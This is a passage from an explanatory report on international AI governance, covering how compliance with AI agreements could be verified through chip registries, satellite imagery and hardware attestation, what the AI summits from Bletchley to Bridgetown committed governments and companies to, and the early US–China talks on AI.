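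| WAICO | A Council of member states | States that ratify | None so far | 38 founding members, ratified by China |

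## Could inspectors tell whether a country was keeping an AI agreement?

Nearly every proposal to restrict AI developers assumes that one government could find out whether another was cheating. Neither the US nor China would hold back its own companies for long if it had only the other's promise to do the same. Checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, known as verification, is much easier for some rules than for others.

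### What inspectors would have to check

A cap on training compute is the easiest rule to check. Inspectors need to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, and how much compute each cluster has used on any one model. They do not have to examine the model or judge whether it is dangerous. Negotiators would still have to agree on what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that researchers disagree over whether a threshold should cover only a model's initial training, or also its later training and the compute used to run it. The wider definition would cover much of a data centre's routine computing.

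To verify a duty to test, inspectors need the same information, because nobody can test a model that its developer has hidden. They must also confirm that the model they receive is the one the developer trained and sells, and that the tests ran as agreed. Then they have to interpret the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with a problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Because the two missiles carried different numbers of warheads, American inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, without opening the canister. No comparable instrument measures the harm a model could do.

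A ban on a type of use is harder still to verify, because inspectors would need access to nearly everything the models do, not just to buildings to count chips or to models to test them. Suppose governments agreed that AI must never attack another country's power grid. An attack might need only a few chips for a short time, and the same model could do lawful work for the rest of the day. To catch it, inspectors would have to constantly monitor what models were doing, including inside armed forces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to future research. Detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

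### A worked example

Suppose inspectors want to detect every training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. To finish such a run in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At 1.5 kW each, the chips would draw about 217 MW, as much as 180,000 American homes. Inspectors would probably notice a cluster that large.

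But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, reaching the same capability takes a ninth of the compute after two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it takes one thirty-sixth.

| Case | Compute needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 217 MW |
| In two years, at threefold a year | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16,000 | 24 MW |
| In two years, at sixfold a year | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,000 | 6 MW |

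These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- Each chip is about as fast as an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.
- The run lasts 100 days without a break. A run of 200 days would need half as many chips.
- The 1.5 kW includes each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. More efficient equipment would make the cluster harder to notice.
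- All the chips are at one site and work on nothing else.
- Algorithms improve at a steady rate. Threefold a year is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, while sixfold is a deliberately fast case, in which AI systems might be doing much of the research.
- The improvements help this capability as much as any other, and small runs as much as large ones. The second part is doubtful, since some important innovations bring different gains at different scales, as Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out.

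To keep covering this capability for two years, negotiators would have to lower a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ninefold in the slower case and 36-fold in the faster one. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters. At about $30,000 a chip, the hardware costs over $4 billion today. In the faster case, it would cost about $120 million two years later, which many governments and companies could afford.

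In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. For this purpose, inspectors could concentrate on the largest computing clusters, which are also the easiest to find. This kind of verification offers little to anyone who wants to prevent a capability from being developed for decades, as MIRI does with superintelligence.

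### Shavit's design and what followed

Most later research starts from a design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which has three parts.

1. On the chip, built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory.
2. In the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
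3. In the supply chain, governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors do not know about.

An inspector takes a random sample of chips and asks the developer which training run produced each chip's snapshot of model weights. The two sides then repeat parts of those runs on a secure machine. If the resulting weights match the snapshots, the developer's transcript of the training is probably genuine. A snapshot that fits no declared run is a sign that the developer has left something out.

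Sampling works very well for large violations. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and used 145,000 of them for a banned run. Each chip in the sample has a 14.5% chance of holding evidence, so inspectors who checked 20 chips would catch the run 96% of the time (1 − 0.855²⁰ ≈ 0.96). If the run used only 4,000 chips, they would need to check about 750 for a 95% chance of catching it.

Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips in use in 2023 lacked the security features the design needs. Developers have bought millions more since. Shavit also acknowledged that the design does not cover small training runs or copies of already trained models.

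Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the developer do the training it declared? Do the resulting models comply with the rules? Were the known data centres used for anything else? Are there data centres that nobody declared? A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part. They propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually be enough to answer all four questions by itself.

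The main methods differ widely in how ready they are.

| Method | What it can reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Usable above about 10 MW |
| On-site inspection | The number of chips, and whether they are running | Usable now, but intrusive |
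| Hardware that attests to its workload | What the chips computed | Needs research |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether activity fits the declaration | Needs research |
| Sampling of training records | Whether a declared run took place | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Usable soon, reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | In use, reliability secret |

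### Finding the chips

New chips should be fairly easy to register, since most come from a few Taiwanese factories and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, they could still halt production at a handful of plants.

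Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify. Even when the owner is known, the building may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips, although it did not try to cover smaller sites.

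Chip tracking has worked poorly under American export controls. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

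Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer estimate, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This unit counts every chip by its computing power relative to an H100. That would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI combined a median of 530,000, based on cases of chips that went missing from legitimate trade, with a median of 700,000, based on reports about dealers who sell them in China. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of the total. The rest depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The analyst newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

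In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in equipment. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the training run in the worked example needs. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Those that did are probably spread among many buyers, since small dealers handle much of the trade.

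The uncertainty in the estimate matters more to an inspector than the median. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the difference would fill nine clusters of the size in the example. If Beijing declared all its chips, Washington could not tell whether the total was right. But smugglers moved these chips when no registry tracked individual chips after their sale, and China had no reason to help because selling them there is legal. An agreement would presumably create a registry and give China a reason to help.

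Inspectors would first use satellite images to look for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. Above that size, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look unusual on a building that small. One a tenth of the size has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or supermarket's. In the worked example, inspectors should still find the 24 MW cluster this way but might well miss the 6 MW one.

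The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can also help, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw a lot of power around the clock, and inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation. Concealment would make all these methods less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

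Inspectors can settle some doubts about compliance by visiting sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also considers video tours and a newer, less invasive check, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km from the server. This could show that a registered chip is still in the right country, but not what it is being used for.

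Inspectors also need the right to enter sites, and governments may hesitate to invoke it. Scher notes that no government has ever requested a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Regular visits are politically easier to arrange. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could provide for them at the largest data centres.

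### Asking the people who know

Many people work on a large training run, and it is hard to keep the run secret from them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. An agreement could give all these workers a safe way to report violations, including regular private meetings with inspectors, and reward them for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money to an engineer in a secret state project.

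Governments could set up such a programme fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state that used a small, carefully vetted team. Interviews have the same weakness, and polygraphs are not reliable enough to make up for it. National intelligence services would keep monitoring other countries regardless of what a treaty said. Their findings are harder to use in public, because a government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out.

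Companies are also automating their own research, so a future project might need far fewer people.

For a ban on research, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would get most of their evidence from people. Scher cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' work computers. A democracy would find some of these hard to accept, even if they worked. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

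### Finding out what the chips are doing

The same machines can train a model or serve customers, so inspectors need to know what the machines are computing. The most direct solution is hardware that produces a verifiable record of its own workload. A chip could use a secret key that its owner cannot read to sign a certificate confirming that a particular model came from particular code and data. Some AI chips already have simple versions of the necessary features, and UK AISI has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

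Baker and colleagues doubt that the current features would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after they have sold the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

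Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres. Network taps would record samples of the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure the chips' power use so that inspectors could check whether it fitted the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging a cluster's traffic where it connects to the outside world. These logs would provide raw evidence of what the cluster did, but they would not help inspectors find undeclared clusters. Inspectors might need a sensor on every chip to get precise results, and researchers have not finished the software to interpret the readings.

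Shavit's method of repeating parts of a training run also needs more work, because researchers do not yet have dependable tests for forged records.

Some researchers would start with simpler accounting. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much compute they use for improving their models, for safety research and for serving customers, and outside auditors to check the figures. A government could then ask a company to move compute from research to customers and check that it had. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with a million chips could still have 60,000 unaccounted for. That accuracy is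 enough to confirm a large shift away from research, but not to rule out the 16,000-chip run in the worked example.

How soon the technical tools will be ready depends mainly on effort. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that inspectors could check compliance with rules on data centres "within a few years" if governments tried seriously. Spending has been small so far. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware designs, about a thousandth of what the chips in the worked example cost. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technology together.

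Until better tools exist, a complete halt would be easier to check than a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten regard switching off a data centre as the reliable last resort, since inspectors can confirm that machines are off without knowing what they would compute. David (in Somerville), who writes that he is not an expert, concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would allow them to reopen for permitted work. Closing data centres would also cut off their ordinary customers, so any such treaty would cost far more without good tools.

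### Inspection without giving away secrets

The more inspectors can see inside a data centre, the more they can learn about things its owner wants to hide, such as model weights and military work.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow three, because Nikita Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal. The United States and China could make a similar compromise on AI by limiting only the computing clusters that satellites can find.

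There are ways to let inspectors check a model without taking it away. With confidential computing, the developer supplies an encrypted model and the inspector supplies encrypted tests. A program that both have examined runs the tests inside a protected part of the chip and releases only the result. Another option is a small data centre that both governments guard. The inspectors provide and operate the computers, and the host controls everything that leaves the building.

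Testing protects a model's weights because each test releases so little information. A pass or fail verdict is a single bit, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about eight trillion bits at one byte per parameter, so nobody could smuggle them out in a few hundred test results.

But each government would also have to trust the equipment. China and the United States would each suspect hidden functions in the other's chips, and a network tap installed for inspection could also be used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine, and taking apart random samples. This is plausible for a sensor but much harder for a processor with billions of transistors. The tests themselves also present a problem. Fixed tests reveal little about the model, but a developer can prepare for them. Human inspectors can follow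 up on a suspicious result, but would learn more secrets in the process. An AI system could do the follow-up and then have its memory wiped, if both governments trusted it.

One worry is that a list of data centres would give an enemy its targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those two governments could deter an attack, and smaller countries might be less willing to publish such a list.

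Military work is the hardest to inspect. If an agreement exempted military data centres, a government could train a banned model in one of them. Without an exemption, inspectors might count the chips there and measure their power use without seeing what they run, which would help them check compliance with a cap on compute. They could not check compliance with a duty to test models this way, because they would need access to the models that armed forces most want to keep secret.

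## What have the AI summits committed governments to?

Verification becomes a practical problem only when governments have promised something specific enough to check. Leaders have held four AI summits since 2023, and each ended in a political declaration that is not legally binding (soft law). Most of the promises are too vague to check. The more specific ones came mainly from smaller groups of governments and from companies, which have a mixed record of keeping them.

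### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. No later summit declaration endorsed by both the United States and China is as frank about the danger.

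The strongest verb in the text is "resolve". The signatories resolved to work together on frontier risks, support an international research network and keep talking. Governments would identify and understand the risks and act "as appropriate", and their policies could differ with national circumstances. They only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities. The only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024, and no one was assigned to check whether the others were met.

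On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went a little further. They met the heads of the main Western AI companies and backed cooperation on testing, according to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). Outsiders could at least check whether this cooperation happened. Four large developers had agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

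### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, endorsed a declaration in which they "affirm our common dedication" to cooperation on AI (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they also backed closer work between their public research bodies.

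The next day, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, the point at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. One example was a model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The British government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that the countries would draw up proposals over the coming months and aim to discuss them before the next summit, in France. China sent delegates to the ministers' session but did not sign.

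This is the closest any of the summits came to a rule that a regulator or a treaty could use, because a licence or a halt needs such a threshold. But the statement that governments signed in Paris nine months later did not mention thresholds.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made separate pledges in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, Samsung and one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The commitments aim to have companies manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and let outsiders see how they do it, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

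The companies' pledges were more specific than anything the governments had agreed to. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and describe what the company would do as a model approached them. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

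But each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body had the power to rule that a model had crossed one. The British government's list of signatories, on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

In March 2025 METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Two of them, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, had signed after Seoul. The other ten were among the original sixteen signatories, though xAI had published only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic had written their first frameworks in 2023, so the summit mostly spread an existing practice.

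In late 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve would have scored 52%. Most of the companies had not specified the level of capability at which they would stop development, although doing so was the central promise of the Seoul summit.

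Some companies have since loosened their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

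That argument has some merit, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their training after the break-ins of 2026. But under the old pledge, outsiders knew in advance when Anthropic would have to stop, while the new policy leaves much more to the company's judgement at the time. Anthropic could still claim to be keeping its Seoul commitment, because it sets its own thresholds and can change them.

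### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, a new name that reflected a change of subject. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories to the final statement. *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 signatories. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

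The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy use and international coordination. In the one short paragraph on safety, they commended the two earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Their firmest promise was to help start the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up six months later. The statement has no deadline for anything else and no means of checking compliance. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

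The subject of the summit texts changed quickly. "Risk" or "risks" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text, once in the Paris text (about the reliability of information) and never in the New Delhi declaration of 2026, which also does not contain the word "safety".

The US and UK gave different reasons for refusing to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also complained about censorship and the cost of EU internet laws, and warned countries against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, according to Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. A spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security.

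Neither explanation fully fits the text. The statement imposed no regulations, so Vance was objecting more to the direction of European policy than to any duty the United States would have taken on. Britain's complaint was fair, but a year later Britain signed a declaration in New Delhi that was no clearer about governance and had almost nothing on national security.

### New Delhi, February 2026

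The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit, the first time since Bletchley that both had endorsed a summit declaration. Counts of the endorsers vary because countries kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February, and three more countries had joined by the 24th, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

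So many governments could sign because the text required little of them. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guidelines. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The strongest phrase is probably "we will work to foster shared understanding", and it comes with a reminder to respect national sovereignty. The text sets no deadline and provides no means of checking compliance. The section on secure AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures", which suited the US government. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes the American signature as a sign of a global move towards such measures.

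Companies also made voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Both are useful, especially for countries whose languages the models handle badly, but neither would stop a dangerous model. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Some participants had hoped middle-sized countries would gain more influence over a technology that American and Chinese companies dominate.

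Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, names prosperity and the trustworthy use of AI as the summit's two priorities in *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rosti wants to establish stable procedures for talks between governments, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). People consulted by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace want more than procedures. Its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports their frustration with summits that agree on principles and then do not carry them out.

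### Safety returns in November 2026

After the break-ins of 2026, some governments did not want to wait for Geneva. President Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Støre of Norway called for control of frontier AI models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call by November, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said they had all committed to three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The meeting led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which governments including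 Canada and the Netherlands published. In it, the leaders declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The developers made more specific commitments. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised mechanisms to shut their models down. They also promised to tell others about known risks and to test for misuse and loss of control, with non-sensitive results going into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked any means of enforcement.

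Two weeks later António Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The hosts, who had not planned a negotiated text, issued a call to action, and Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). No government has accepted this deadline, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

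The United States sent a diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. The Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from either government. The hosts also planned a fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the article noted that the plan named no donors.

According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed Macron's Paris Call by the time he argued, in a video message, that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market. Mottley wanted buyers to purchase an AI system only if it could be switched off. Either idea would turn soft law into a binding rule without a treaty, since each government controls access to its own market and its own purchases,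 but no government has yet done this.

### The meetings on military AI

The main summits leave weapons to a parallel series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action there. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia.

In Seoul in September 2024, about the same number endorsed a more concrete "Blueprint for Action", which included a principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States supported it. China sent a delegation but declined to endorse it. Support fell at the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The text called on governments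 to keep humans responsible for AI weapons, set clear chains of command, assess risks and test their systems.

China's refusal in Seoul is consistent with the idea that countries drop out as texts become more specific. The American refusal at the third meeting may have had a different cause, because the US government had changed since the second meeting and the Trump administration might have rejected a vaguer text too.

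### What has lasted

The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is a scientific report. Governments there agreed to a "State of the Science" study led by Yoshua Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. About a hundred experts contributed, and some 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. A second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, but the United States declined to back it, according to Time. Unlike the UN panel, the report deals mainly with dangers from general-purpose AI, and it gives officials who disagree about policy a common description of what the models can do.

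The network of national institutes that test models has also lasted. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon followed. After the Seoul statement of intent, institutes from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. The institutes have run joint tests, including tests of AI agents, partly to find out why laboratories in different countries get different results from the same model.

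The British and American institutes and the international network have all dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, with instructions to work on voluntary standards, guard against burdensome foreign rules and assess rivals' models. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members still do much of the same technical work, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed in July 2026, but the network now presents itself as a group of measurement specialists. It has no authority to act on their findings.

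### Does soft law build habits?

Defenders of the summits argue that governments rarely begin with binding rules on a new technology. They say governments first need shared facts, a common vocabulary and officials who know each other, and companies need time to get used to being examined. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments. The government replied that the companies' pledges were "a historic first".

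The safety frameworks are the best evidence for this view. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework, and the EU's code of practice includes a similar document as a way to comply with the AI Act. Legislators could copy a practice that companies had already accepted, which made both texts easier to write and harder for the industry to oppose. A promise made in Seoul has thus become a legal duty in California and the EU, though both legislatures could have acted without the summit.

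The case is weaker that the summits established shared facts or built habits of cooperation between rivals. The governments that met in New Delhi, weeks after Bengio's second report, did not mention risk at all in their declaration. If the summits had built a common view of the danger, the declarations should have become more precise as the evidence improved. Leaders returned to the subject only after the break-ins, which suggests that the break-ins influenced them more than three years of meetings had. China has never belonged to the institutes' network, so the daily work that is supposed to create trust has mostly taken place among countries that already trusted each other.

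| Summit | United States and China | Main promise | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Both signed | Cooperate to understand frontier risks | Two full scientific reports, and national testing institutes |
| Seoul, 2024, governments | United States only | Develop shared thresholds for severe risk | No common thresholds |
| Seoul, 2024, companies | Companies from both | Publish frameworks, and stop if risks become intolerable | Ten of 16 published on time, and Anthropic later dropped its pause pledge |
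| Paris, 2025 | China only | Support the UN's panel and dialogue, and wider access to AI | Both UN institutions at work |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Both signed | Take note of voluntary initiatives | No obligations |
| Military AI, 2023–2026 | Both in The Hague, United States only in Seoul, neither in A Coruña | Keep humans responsible for AI weapons | No obligations, and fewer signatories |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No known signature by either government | Independent assessment, incident warnings and shutdown mechanisms | Too early to judge |
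| Bridgetown, November 2026 | No known commitment from either | Agree on a risk framework within a year | Proposal only |

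## What came of the US–China talks on AI from 2023 to 2025?

The United States and China attended most of the AI summits, but only as two delegations among dozens. In November 2023, their presidents agreed to set up direct talks on AI. The official record of the next two years consists mainly of readouts, the summaries each government publishes of a meeting. Diplomats draft these carefully, so comparing the two versions is a good way to find out what each government thought it had agreed to.

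### Woodside, November 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they wanted to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement to hold talks but did not mention risk or safety.

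The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also found the Chinese statement vaguer. It called the result modest because the form and content of the talks remained unclear. Washington had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, while Beijing's commitment covered AI in general, which could include American export controls on chips.

### One day in Geneva

The first meeting took six months to arrange, and the two governments still described its agenda differently. The US described it as AI risk and safety. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could include chips.

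The delegations, each with roughly nine officials, met on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, the South China Morning Post reported.

According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans argued for safe and trustworthy AI, raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC", and affirmed the need for open lines of communication about the risks. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that the Chinese delegation wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and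 repression". The two governments announced no commitments and no date for a second meeting. They also issued no joint statement, though China-US Focus (2024) noted that nobody had expected one. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, judged that the talks produced "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

### Why there was no second round

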